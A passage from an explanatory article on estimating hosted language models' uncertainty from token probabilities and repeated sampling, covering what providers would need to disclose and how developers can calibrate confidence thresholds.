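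Comparing several answers from the same model also needs only text, but it depends more on the provider. OpenAI's chat interface can return up to 128 answers to one request, and OpenAI charges for the tokens in all of them. Anthropic's compatibility layer returns one at a time, so ten answers take ten requests. OpenAI's GPT-6 models do not accept a temperature setting when reasoning is on, so a developer cannot then reproduce the sampling conditions researchers used to test semantic entropy.

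### What a provider would have to disclose

To interpret a hosted model's probabilities, an outsider would need to know:

- the exact version of the model, including any compression, with a new identifier whenever either changes;
- whether the values come from before or after temperature, filtering and other adjustments;
- the probability of the written token, even if it is outside the list;
- which parts of the output the values cover, including hidden reasoning and tool calls;
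- how much the values vary between identical requests.

A provider worried about its model being copied could calculate the entropy of the full distribution itself and return one number per token. This would avoid the errors of estimating entropy from a short list of probabilities, and would probably reveal much less about the model's final layer. The provider could also return these numbers for hidden reasoning without showing the text.

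The outsider would still have to trust that number. Anyone can recalculate an open model's values by running the same text through the published parameters, but for a closed model this requires someone with access to the parameters, such as an independent auditor. A developer without that access can still compare the reported values with the model's accuracy on a set of questions with known answers. This test can produce a usable threshold even if only the provider knows how the values are calculated, but the threshold remains valid only while the model and the calculation stay the same.
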